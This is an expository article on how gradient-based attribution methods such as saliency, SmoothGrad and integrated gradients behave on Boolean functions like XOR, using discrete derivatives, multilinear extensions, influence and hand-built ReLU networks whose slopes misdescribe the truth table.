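# Gradient-based attribution on Boolean functions such as XOR

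## Boolean functions, XOR and gradient-based attribution

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a neural network's output by giving each input a score computed from the gradient, which measures how fast the output rises or falls as each input changes slightly. Researchers developed these methods mostly on images, where a pixel can become slightly brighter. The inputs of Boolean functions, the yes-or-no functions of logic and circuit design, cannot change slightly because each is either 0 or 1. A neural network can still learn a Boolean function perfectly, but it accepts any real numbers as inputs, so it can have gradients at points where the function has none. XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, is a small and convenient case for studying what those gradients mean.

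### Truth tables and gates

A Boolean function f: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1} takes n bits and returns one bit. O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* gives the behaviour of a circuit and the voting rule of a two-candidate election as examples. A truth table specifies the function by listing its output for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, so a function of two bits needs four rows and a function of ten needs 1,024. With the bits as coordinates, each row corresponds to a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. These points are the corners of a square when n = 2, a cube when n = 3, and a higher-dimensional cube when n is larger.

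AND is 1 only when both inputs are 1. OR is 1 when at least one input is 1. XOR, short for "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

| x1 | x2 | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Parity extends XOR to more inputs: it is 1 when the number of ones is odd.

An input is decisive at a corner if flipping it alone changes the output there. Both inputs of XOR are decisive at all four corners, but neither input of AND is decisive at (0,0), because flipping one still leaves the other at 0. In XOR, the direction of an input's effect also depends on the other input. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output when x2 is 0 and lowers it when x2 is 1, whereas raising an input of AND or OR never lowers the output.

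This reversal also means that no linear formula a·x1 + b·x2 + c can compute XOR. For any a, b and c, the formula's values at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as its values at (0,1) and (1,0). For XOR, the two sums are 0 and 2.

Some authors code the bits as −1 and 1, as O'Donnell mostly does. The choice is a matter of taste in logic, but it affects attribution. Moving from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles the distance between corners, which halves the slopes. Some methods also multiply the slope by the input's value, which always gives 0 for an input of 0 but not for an input of −1.

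### Networks that reproduce a truth table

A network that computes XOR needs something nonlinear, and the usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each sum. The ReLU then keeps the positive results and replaces the negative ones with 0, so that ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). With one hidden layer the whole network is

F(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

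where the W's are weights and the b's constants. Deeper networks repeat the pattern.

Every ReLU is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. A given combination of on and off units holds over a region of the input space, where the network is a linear function, w·x + b, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. The gradient at an input is the w of its region, and a neighbouring region may have a quite different w.

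Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, which measures the gap between the network's outputs and the correct answers on a set of examples. For a Boolean function with few inputs, that set can be the entire truth table. A function with twelve inputs has 4,096 rows, few enough to train and test on all of them. Accuracy of 100% then means the network is correct on every possible input, whereas an image classifier with the same score could still fail on images it hasn't seen.

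Accuracy usually counts an output as correct if it falls on the right side of a threshold, so 0.8 may pass for 1. An exact fit requires the network's output to equal the Boolean function at every corner. Even an exact fit fixes the network's values only at the corners. The loss has no term for the points between corners, but the gradient at a corner depends on the network's values at the points immediately around it.

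### From slopes to scores

A feature attribution method takes a model and one input and returns a score for each coordinate of the input, meant to measure how much that coordinate contributed to the prediction. Wang and colleagues point out that this task has no unique solution. There is one unknown score per coordinate but only one prediction to explain, so we need additional conditions on what makes a set of scores good. The methods below all start from the partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ, the slope of the output with respect to coordinate i.

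Saliency is the oldest and plainest of them:

saliencyᵢ(x) = |∂F/∂xᵢ|, taken at x itself

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, arrived at gradient-based attribution by starting from linear models. If a class score is w·x + b, the size of each weight indicates how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a particular image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. Backpropagation, which is also used for training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. They tested the resulting maps by using them to locate objects in the ILSVRC-2013 image challenge. Their network, trained only on image labels, reached a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning system, which was trained on the localisation task. The gradients therefore carried information about where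 the object was, at least in photographs.

In the same paper, the signal passes back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input is greater than 0. This makes the slope 0 when the input is exactly 0, where the function has a kink and no single slope. The rule for this case hardly matters for photographs, but it can matter for Boolean functions, because their inputs are round numbers and a kink can easily fall exactly on a corner of the input space.

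Saliency takes the absolute value of the gradient, which discards the sign. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left it out of their comparison in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* because it cannot separate evidence for an output from evidence against it. The sign is not always easy to interpret, though. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that brightening a ball's pixels may count for the class "ball" on a dark background and against it on a bright one. The sign of one input's effect depends on the values of the others, much as in XOR.

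Gradient × input keeps the sign and multiplies by the input's value:

(gradient × input)ᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Ancona and colleagues justify multiplying the gradient by the input with a linear model of two investments, where the final capital is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show how much one more unit of each investment would add. For somebody who put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the contributions are 1,050 and 100, which reverses the ranking. They call the slopes a local attribution and the contributions a global one. A drawback of the multiplication is that an input of 0 always scores 0, a side effect Smilkov and colleagues describe for black pixels. This is a severe problem on Boolean inputs. At the corner (0,0) of XOR, changing either input alone changes the output, but gradient × input gives both a score of 0 whatever the network has learned.

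SmoothGrad, from the same paper by Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ at x + εₖ, with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²)

The motive for averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input was that gradients in image networks fluctuate sharply with changes too small for a person to notice, so a local average should be more meaningful than the gradient at a single point. Noise of 10 to 20% of the input range gave the clearest attribution maps, and using more than 50 samples added little. For a Boolean input such as (0, 1), nearly all of the noisy samples fall at points where the Boolean function is undefined.

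Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients (IG), which average along a line instead. One chooses a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever is to be explained, such as a black image. IG then follows the straight line from x′ to x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. The scores satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output from the baseline x′ to the input x. The strength of this guarantee depends on the baseline, and there is no obvious baseline for logic. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that tests attribution methods on small models, provides correct answers for single AND and OR units but not for general Boolean formulas, citing this difficulty.

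*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which also compares the input with a baseline. In its basic form, DeepLIFT replaces the slope of each ReLU with the ratio of the ReLU's change in output to its change in input between the baseline and the actual input.

All of these methods remain in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still compares plain gradients, SmoothGrad, IG and DeepLIFT. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) applies gradient attribution to logic gates, scoring five features of each gate to find malicious circuitry. Each explanation takes 0.16 milliseconds, seven times faster than SHAP. The method changes each feature by 0.01 and measures the change in the prediction of an XGBoost classifier. XGBoost normally builds its prediction from decision trees, whose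 output moves in steps, so a change that small has no effect unless it crosses a threshold. The lack of a usable slope can therefore be a problem in practical applications as well as toy problems.

### A slope of zero where the output has changed

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of plain gradients with a network of one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

From x = 0 to x = 1 the output climbs steadily from 0 to 1. Beyond that the ReLU is off and the output stays at 1. Take 0 as the baseline and 2 as the input. The output has changed from 0 to 1, and x is the only thing that could have changed it, yet the slope at 2 is 0. The authors call the requirement that fails here sensitivity: if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature should get a score other than zero. Working through the formulas gives:

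| Method | Score for x = 2 |
|---|---|
| Saliency | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 2 · 0 = 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.3 | about 0.0004 on average |
| IG, baseline 0 | 2 · ½ = 1 |
| DeepLIFT, baseline 0 | 2 · ½ = 1 |

SmoothGrad barely helps because noise of that size almost never moves the input below 1. IG succeeds because half of its path runs through the sloping part of the function.

The example uses an input of 2, which does not occur in a truth table, but it can be rescaled to use only 0 and 1. The rescaled network, g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x), outputs 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so it exactly fits the Boolean identity function. Its slope is 2 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1, although flipping the input changes the output by exactly 1 in both cases.

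Shrikumar and colleagues use the two-input function 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), which matches OR exactly on binary inputs. At (1,1), both gradients are 0. This is harder to call a mistake, because setting either input alone to 0 doesn't change the output. The problem is worse at (1,0), where the ReLU's input is exactly 0. The usual convention sets the ReLU's derivative to 0 at that point, so both gradients are 0, even though setting x1 to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

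### Two senses of "faithful"

The slope of 0 in g correctly describes the network, because g is flat at x = 1 and a small change in x there has no effect. It is an error only if it is meant to describe the Boolean function, whose output at that corner depends entirely on x. An attribution is faithful to the network if it is true of the trained network's real-valued behaviour, and faithful to the function if it is true of the Boolean function at the corners.

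In most applications the distinction is hard to draw because the true function is unknown. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms partly because experiments could not separate a model's errors from those of an attribution method. A model that fits a truth table exactly has no error at any corner, but the two senses can still differ.

In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) trained networks to 100% accuracy on Boolean formulas and compared several attribution methods on them. They remarked that although XOR is not differentiable, the networks had learned a gradient for it. They suggested that this gradient likely contains some interpolation from other, differentiable features and "may not be a completely faithful representation of the underlying Boolean function".

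The remark is rightly cautious, because it was proposed after the fact to explain a set of benchmark scores and was not tested separately. It is also partly wrong. AND and OR, like XOR, are defined only at the corners, so they are no more differentiable than XOR. If XOR is a special case, there must be another reason, perhaps that each input reverses the effect of the other. The remaining conjecture is that a network can be right about every row of the XOR table and still have slopes that misdescribe it. Two inputs give only four corners, so it is practical to write such networks out by hand and compare their slopes with the table row by row.

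## What can stand in for a gradient when inputs are only 0 or 1

Checking a network's slopes against a truth table requires a counterpart of the slope that depends only on the table. The usual choice is the discrete derivative, the change in output when one input goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. Every Boolean function has discrete derivatives, and for XOR they equal the gradient of a short polynomial at the points where each input is 0 or 1.

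### Why no Boolean function has a gradient

The partial derivative of f with respect to x1 is the limit of

(f(x1 + h, x2) − f(x1, x2)) / h

as h shrinks to 0. The limit requires values of f at points arbitrarily close to (x1, x2), and a Boolean function has none. From any corner, the nearest point where it has a value is another corner, a full unit away. The outputs in the truth table play no part in this argument, so it applies to AND and OR exactly as it applies to XOR.

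Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues attribute the failure of gradient methods on XOR to the missing gradient, but all Boolean functions lack a gradient, so this cannot explain why the methods fail on XOR in particular. The explanation also fails for a trained ReLU network, which has a gradient almost everywhere, whichever truth table it has learned.

In *∂𝔹 nets*, Wright (2023) designs networks that train on real numbers between 0 and 1 and then convert to Boolean logic without loss of accuracy. Wright describes negated XOR as "not differentiable" and replaces it with the formula 1 − w + x(2w − 1), where x and w are the inputs. AND and OR are harder to replace. The product x·y agrees with AND when both inputs are 0 or 1. However, two inputs of 0.6 both count as true because they exceed ½, while their product, 0.36, counts as false. Taking the smaller of x and y avoids that error, but then the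 slope with respect to the larger input is 0, so training gets no signal from it. Wright instead starts from the smaller input and adds an amount that depends on the average of both and is always too small to move the result across ½.

### The discrete derivative

Couceiro, Marichal and Waldhauser (2011), in *Locally monotone Boolean and pseudo-Boolean functions*, give the definition for bits of 0 and 1:

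Δᵢf(x) = f(x with xᵢ set to 1) − f(x with xᵢ set to 0)

O'Donnell uses bits of −1 and 1, which are 2 apart, so he divides the difference by 2. He uses the term "discrete gradient" for the list of all n discrete derivatives at a corner.

At the corner (1,0) of XOR, Δ1 is XOR(1,0) − XOR(0,0) = 1 − 0 = 1, and Δ2 is XOR(1,1) − XOR(1,0) = 0 − 1 = −1. The same calculation at every corner gives these pairs (Δ1, Δ2):

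| Corner (x1, x2) | XOR | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0,1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1,0) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1,1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

A nonzero entry means that flipping the input at that corner changes the output. The sign shows how the output changes when the input goes from 0 to 1, even at corners where the input is already 1. At (1,1), for example, XOR has Δ1 = −1, so lowering x1 to 0 raises the output. Because Δ1 always compares x1 = 1 with x1 = 0, it depends only on x2. It therefore has the same value at (0,0) and (1,0), which lie on the same edge of the square.

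### A polynomial with the right slopes

A polynomial in two variables that is linear in each of them separately has the form

a + b·x1 + c·x2 + d·x1·x2

The four rows of the XOR table determine its four coefficients. The row (0,0) gives a = 0. The rows (1,0) and (0,1) then give b = 1 and c = 1. At (1,1) all four coefficients must add up to 0, so d = −2. The result is the multilinear extension of XOR:

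x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2

A second derivation works for any number of inputs. Each row with output 1 gets a product, with a factor of xᵢ for every input that is 1 and (1 − xᵢ) for every input that is 0. This product is 1 on its own row and 0 on all the others, so the sum of the products reproduces the table. For XOR the sum is (1 − x1)·x2 + x1·(1 − x2), which expands to the same polynomial. The extension of AND is x1·x2, and that of OR is x1 + x2 − x1·x2. O'Donnell shows that every Boolean function has exactly one extension of this kind.

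The gradient of the XOR polynomial is

(1 − 2·x2, 1 − 2·x1)

At (0,0) this is (1, 1), at (0,1) it is (−1, 1), at (1,0) it is (1, −1), and at (1,1) it is (−1, −1). These values match the XOR column of the table because, with the other inputs fixed, the polynomial is a straight line in xᵢ, and the slope of a straight line over a distance of 1 equals the change in its value. *On the compounding of higher order monotonic pseudo-Boolean functions* (2021) gives the general result that the partial derivative of a multilinear extension is the multilinear extension of the discrete derivative.

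Other smooth extensions match the discrete derivative only on average along each edge. The slope can vary along the edge, so at a corner it may differ from the discrete derivative or even have the wrong sign.

Between the corners, the polynomial gives the probability that the output is 1 when each bit is independently 1 with probability xᵢ. O'Donnell sets this result as an exercise. For XOR with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, exactly one bit is 1 with probability 0.9·0.8 + 0.1·0.2 = 0.74, and the polynomial gives 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.36 = 0.74. SmoothGrad would still give the discrete derivative at a corner, because it averages this polynomial's gradient over noisy copies of the corner, and the noise has mean zero and is independent across inputs.

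The XOR table doesn't rule out a network whose slopes at the corners match those of the polynomial. Such a network would get perfect saliency scores on XOR, because in every row, both inputs are decisive and both would score 1.

Discrete derivatives can also guide a search, as gradients do. In *Computing High-Degree Polynomial Gradients in Memory*, Bhattacharya, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) designed circuits that compute, for all inputs at once, how much a polynomial's value would change if each input were flipped on its own. For each flip, the circuits add the coefficients of the terms that would become nonzero and subtract the coefficients of the terms that would become zero. For the XOR polynomial at (1,0), flipping x2 makes the terms x2 and −2·x1·x2 nonzero and makes no term zero. Their coefficients are 1 and −2, so the output changes by −1, from 1 to 0. With a version of the method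 adapted to logical clauses, their hardware solved a satisfiability problem of 14 variables and 64 clauses by flipping one variable at a time, without needing any values between 0 and 1.

### What sets XOR apart

AND and OR have no negative entries in the table of discrete derivatives, so raising an input never lowers the output. This makes them monotone, unlike XOR.

Of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, only XOR and its negation are non-monotone. This count follows Couceiro and colleagues, who call a function monotone if the direction of each input's effect is fixed. They therefore include functions such as "x1 and not x2", where one input only ever lowers the output.

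The coefficient of x1·x2 in the multilinear extension measures how much one input changes the effect of the other. It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. The discrete derivative of a Boolean function can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the −2 for XOR means that switching one input from 0 to 1 changes the effect of the other from 1 to −1.

Couceiro and colleagues also show that if flipping one input of a larger function can reverse the effect of another, then fixing the remaining inputs at some values leaves exactly XOR or its negation, even if the formula has no XOR symbol. Not every non-monotone function can be reduced to XOR or its negation this way. Their counterexample is x1 − x1·x2 + x2·x3, which outputs x1 when x2 is 0 and x3 when x2 is 1. The effect of x2 is x3 − x1, which is −1 when x1 = 1 and x3 = 0, and 1 when x1 = 0 and x3 = 1. Getting from one case to the other takes two flips, and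 the effect is 0 after the first.

XOR is also not linearly separable, meaning that no straight line separates the corners with output 1 from those with output 0. A line does this for AND (x1 + x2 = 1.5) and for OR (x1 + x2 = 0.5). Suppose XOR were 1 exactly when a·x1 + b·x2 exceeded some threshold. If a were positive, raising x1 could never lower the output, and if a were negative, raising x1 could never raise it. But raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises XOR when x2 = 0 and lowers it when x2 = 1. O'Donnell's exercises extend this to any number of inputs: in a function that applies a threshold to a weighted sum, each input's effect has a fixed direction.

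The converse is false, since (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) is monotone but no threshold on a weighted sum computes it. The function is 1 at (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1) and 0 at (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1), yet for any choice of weights, the weighted sums of the first pair of inputs add up to the same total as those of the second pair. An experiment that compares only XOR with AND therefore cannot show whether a method does poorly on reversals or on functions that aren't linearly separable. Adding this four-input function would help separate the two explanations.

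Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues mention the reversal only to explain the poor results of methods based on the Shapley value, which averages an input's contribution over combinations of the other inputs. Averaging causes the same problem for gradients.

### Influence, and how averaging erases XOR

Attribution scores describe one input at a time, but people often want to know which features matter to a model overall. For a Boolean function, the standard measure is influence, the average size of the discrete derivative over all 2ⁿ corners:

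Infᵢ(f) = average of |Δᵢf(x)|

Since |Δᵢf| is 1 where input i is decisive and 0 elsewhere, influence is also the fraction of corners at which the input is decisive. Each input of a two-input AND has influence ½. In a ten-input AND, each input's influence is only 1/512, because an input is decisive only when the other nine are all 1. In parity, every input is decisive at every corner, so every influence is 1, the maximum.

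The geneticist Lionel Penrose introduced the idea of influence in 1946 to study voting, and the lawyer John Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965. According to O'Donnell, Banzhaf sued the board of Nassau County, New York, after proving that its voting system gave some towns no influence. The six votes had weights of 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, and a motion needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest votes total at least 59, while one of them with all three smaller votes totals at most 56. The first three votes therefore have influence ½ each and the others 0. The fourth vote can never change the result, even though the weighted sum has a slope of 21 with respect to it.

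The trouble starts when the average keeps the signs:

average of Δᵢf(x) = (average of f where xᵢ = 1) − (average of f where xᵢ = 0)

For a monotone function, Δᵢ is never negative, so its signed average equals the influence. For XOR, Δ1 is 1 in two rows and −1 in the other two, so the average is 0. The same happens for parity with more inputs. Δᵢ is 1 when the other inputs contain an even number of ones and −1 when they contain an odd number, and each case covers half of the corners, so the signed average is 0 even though the input is decisive everywhere.

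Averaging signed gradients over a complete truth table thus gives 0 for every input of XOR, even if the network's slopes are right in every row. Taking absolute values before averaging avoids this cancellation. If the slopes equal the discrete derivatives, the average saliency of an input is then exactly its influence.

The signed average can also mislead when the rows are not equally common. For XOR, the average of Δ1 is 1 − 2p, where p is the share of examples in which x2 is 1, so it depends only on how often x2 is 1. At p = 0.9 the average is −0.8, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that x1 lowers the output. With more inputs, the averages shrink quickly. In ten-input parity, if each bit is independently 1 a quarter of the time, the signed average is (½)⁹, or about 0.002.

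Some statistical methods use signed averages legitimately. *Influence as soft sparsity* (Biau, 2026) estimates functions of many yes-or-no features from noisy data. The method compares the average outcome with and without each feature, and keeps those with a large enough difference. It assumes that the function is monotone, as when each additional risk factor can only increase a patient's risk of disease. Under that assumption, the difference equals the influence. With enough data from XOR, the same procedure would find differences close to 0 and discard both of the inputs that determine the answer.

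### The same result in Fourier coefficients

The Fourier expansion of a Boolean function makes the cancellation visible in the formula. Replace each bit xᵢ by uᵢ = 2xᵢ − 1, which is −1 or 1, and rewrite the multilinear extension in terms of the u's. The Fourier coefficients are the numbers in front of each product:

| Function | Constant | u1 | u2 | u1·u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
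| OR | ¾ | ¼ | ¼ | −¼ |
| XOR | ½ | 0 | 0 | −½ |

The signed average of Δᵢ is twice the coefficient of the first-degree term uᵢ. This gives ½ for AND and 0 for XOR. Biau and O'Donnell both derive that influence depends on every coefficient whose product contains uᵢ. For outputs of 0 and 1, it is four times the sum of their squares. For AND that is 4·(1/16 + 1/16) = ½, and for XOR it is 4·¼ = 1. The factors of 2 and 4 disappear if the outputs are −1 and 1, like the inputs. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare also point out this difference in scale.

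O'Donnell's exercises include the general inequality that the absolute value of the signed average is never greater than the influence, and the two are equal only if the input's effect never changes sign. Parity is the extreme case, since its only nonzero coefficient apart from the constant belongs to the product of all n inputs, so averaging over any one input removes the effect of all the others. For example, if ten bits are random and nine are known, their parity is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

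## Networks that compute XOR exactly but have different gradients

A network that reproduces the XOR table exactly can have slopes that match the discrete derivatives, slopes with the wrong sign, or slopes of 0 at all four inputs. A few ReLUs are enough to build an example of each.

### The textbook network

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* uses XOR as its first worked example of a neural network. The chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* shows that the best linear model outputs ½ in every row, and then solves the problem with two hidden ReLUs:

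F(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

| Corner | Input to first ReLU | Input to second ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 |

Both ReLUs depend only on the sum x1 + x2, so the network's slopes with respect to x1 and x2 are equal at every point. The discrete derivatives of XOR at (1,0) are 1 and −1, and no function of the sum alone can have those slopes.

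As the sum increases from 0 to 2, the output rises with slope 1, peaks at a sum of 1, and falls with slope −1. The corners (1,0) and (0,1) are on the peak, where the computed slope depends on the value c that the software uses for the derivative of ReLU at 0. The chain rule gives a slope of 1 − 2c for both inputs. The corner (0,0) is also on a kink, because the output is flat for negative sums, and the computed slope there is c for both inputs.

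| Corner | Discrete derivatives | Gradient, c = 0 | Gradient, c = 1 | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |
| (0,1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| (1,0) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| (1,1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

With c = 1, every slope has the right size, so saliency would look perfect in all four rows. But the slope still has the wrong sign for one input at (0,1) and one at (1,0). Saliency doesn't show this because it takes absolute values.

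The SmoothGrad column assumes noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 and a very large number of samples. Half of the noisy copies of (1,0) fall on each side of the peak, so their slopes of 1 and −1 cancel. SmoothGrad therefore gives both inputs 0, even though both are decisive. With 50 samples, the average would typically miss 0 by about 0.14, and both inputs would get the same value.

### What software returns at a kink

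In the chapter's XOR network, three of the four corners put a ReLU at exactly 0, where it has a kink. The chapter advises readers not to worry about the kink, on the grounds that when a program evaluates ReLU at 0, the true value was probably a small number that the computer rounded to 0. That reasoning doesn't apply to this network, because its zeros involve no rounding.

*Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) reports that the main deep learning libraries, TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, all use c = 0. Any value from 0 to 1 is a subgradient, the slope of a line that touches ReLU at 0 and never rises above it. PyTorch's choice follows a rule in its documentation page *Autograd mechanics*, which is to use the subgradient of smallest size for convex functions such as ReLU. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable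 Functions* (2020) accepts any real number for c, on the grounds that a program could treat 0 as a separate case with its own formula. Under that rule, 1 − 2c could also be any real number.

Even with c fixed at 0, the computed derivative depends on how the function is written. *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2020) compares ReLU(t) with ReLU(−t) + t, which is the same function. At t = 0, TensorFlow returned a derivative of 0 for the first version and 1 for the second. It also returned 1 for the second minus the first, which is 0 everywhere and so has a true derivative of 0.

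The same trick works on the XOR network. Replacing its second ReLU with ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + x1 + x2 − 1 leaves the output unchanged for all real inputs, but changes the gradient that the library reports at (1,0) from (1, 1) to (−1, −1).

Writing ReLU as the larger of t and 0 gives another gradient at t = 0. According to the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions*, the library's maximum function splits the gradient evenly between tied inputs, so the derivative there is 0.5. The XOR network's gradient at (1,0) would then be (0, 0).

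Splitting ties can also help. Wright considers, but does not adopt, a formula for negated XOR that uses only minima and maxima. The corresponding formula for XOR is

max(min(x1, 1 − x2), min(1 − x1, x2))

This formula has a tie at every corner. If the software splits the gradient evenly between the tied terms, the slopes at all four corners have the right sign but half the right size.

These results are partly constrained. Park, Chun and Lee, in *What does automatic differentiation compute for neural networks?*, prove that the software returns a Clarke subderivative if it processes one input at a time and each ReLU has its own bias (the constant added to its weighted sum). For a ReLU network, a Clarke subderivative is a weighted average of the gradients in the regions that meet at the point. In the textbook network, the regions that meet at (1,0) have gradients (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Every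 weighted average of these has two equal entries, so none equals the correct pair, (1, −1).

In theory, a network whose weights are random real numbers almost never lands on a kink. Bertoin and colleagues tested this by training two copies of a digit classifier from the same initial weights on the same sequence of examples, with c = 0 in one and c = 1 in the other. The copies stayed identical until iteration 65, when the input to one ReLU was exactly 0. The limited precision of 32-bit numbers caused this, and the divergence disappeared at 64 bits.

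At the corner (0,0), a ReLU in the first layer receives only its bias, so a bias of 0 puts it on the kink whatever its weights are, and higher precision would not help. If a network has no biases, all of its ReLUs receive 0 at that corner, and the libraries report a gradient of 0 whatever function the network has learned.

### Wrong and right slopes away from the kinks

The wrong signs at (1,0) are not just an effect of the kink, however. Moving the peak from a sum of 1 to a sum of 1.5 gives another exact fit:

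F(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) − 4·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) − 1

No corner is on a kink now, so the gradient at each corner is an ordinary derivative that doesn't depend on the software. It is (1, 1) at (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), and (−3, −3) at (1,1). Between (1,0) and (1,1), the output rises from 1 to 1.5 and then drops to 0. The slope of 1 at (1,0) correctly describes the start of that path, but the truth table contains only the two endpoints. SmoothGrad, again with noise of 0.15, gives about 0.96 for both inputs at (1,0), because nearly all of the noisy copies are on the rising side.

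A different pair of ReLUs gives a network with other strengths:

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) = |x1 − x2|

This network also computes XOR exactly. Its gradient is correct at (1,0) and (0,1), where the textbook network's gradient is wrong. At (0,0) and (1,1), both ReLUs are at their kinks and their contributions cancel, so the gradient is (0, 0) for any value of c.

Five ReLUs are enough to get everything right:

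F(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − ½) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) + ReLU(x1 − x2 − ½) + ReLU(x2 − x1 − ½) − 1

The three ReLUs that depend on the sum have a combined slope of 1 at (0,0), 0 at (0,1) and (1,0), and −1 at (1,1). The two that depend on the difference are off at (0,0) and (1,1), and add (1, −1) to the gradient at (1,0) and (−1, 1) at (0,1). The gradient therefore matches all eight discrete derivatives. The network also fits the truth table exactly, with none of the four inputs on a kink, so neither ReLUs nor XOR make wrong slopes unavoidable.

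### Zero slope at every corner

Now take any exact fit and pass each input through a ramp before it reaches the network:

r(t) = 2·ReLU(t − ¼) − 2·ReLU(t − ¾)

The ramp r(t) is 0 up to t = ¼, rises linearly to 1 at t = ¾, and stays there. Since r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, the network F(r(x1), r(x2)) has the same truth table as F. Both ramps are flat near every corner, so the gradient there is 0. By contrast, the one-ReLU example of Sundararajan and colleagues was flat on only one side.

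With a gradient of 0 at every corner, saliency would score every input 0 in every row, so it could not rank them. The same construction gives zero gradients at the corners for AND, OR and parity. Integrated gradients from (0,0) to (1,0) would still give x1 a score of 1, because the path crosses the steep part of the ramp.

SmoothGrad partly recovers the correct attributions. If F is the multilinear extension of XOR, noise of 0.15 moves about 5% of the samples onto the slope of a given ramp. The average gradient at (1,0) is then about (0.09, −0.09), which has the right signs but roughly a tenth of the right size. Making the ramp steeper, so that it rises only between 0.45 and 0.55, reduces both scores to about 0.01 in magnitude.

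### A steep slope for an irrelevant input

The opposite error is also easy to produce. Add a third input that has no effect on the truth table:

F(x1, x2, x3) = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 + c·x3·(1 − x3)

Here c is any constant. The last term is 0 whether x3 is 0 or 1, so the network still computes the XOR of x1 and x2 at all eight corners. The slope with respect to x3 is c·(1 − 2·x3), which is c at x3 = 0 and −c at x3 = 1. With c = 100, saliency gives the irrelevant input x3 a score of 100 at every corner, and gives the decisive inputs x1 and x2 a score of 1 each.

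Averaging the slopes does not show that x1 and x2 matter and x3 doesn't. SmoothGrad leaves the slope for x3 unchanged, as it does the slopes of the XOR polynomial. Over the complete truth table, the signed slopes average 0 for all three inputs, while their absolute values average 1 for x1 and x2 but 100 for x3.

A network made only of ReLUs cannot compute the curve x3·(1 − x3) exactly, but it can use a triangular bump instead. The function ReLU(x3) − 2·ReLU(x3 − ½) rises from 0 at x3 = 0 to ½ at x3 = ½, then returns to 0 at x3 = 1. Replacing ReLU(x3) with ReLU(x3 + 1) − 1 moves the kink at x3 = 0 to x3 = −1, so the gradient is defined at x3 = 0 and the function is unchanged between 0 and 1.

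### Any gradient at any corner

A more general version of the extra term can set each slope separately. Let v be a corner, and let P(x) be the product that the multilinear extension uses for that row, which is 1 at v and 0 at every other corner. Then add

t · (1 − 2vᵢ) · xᵢ·(1 − xᵢ) · P(x)

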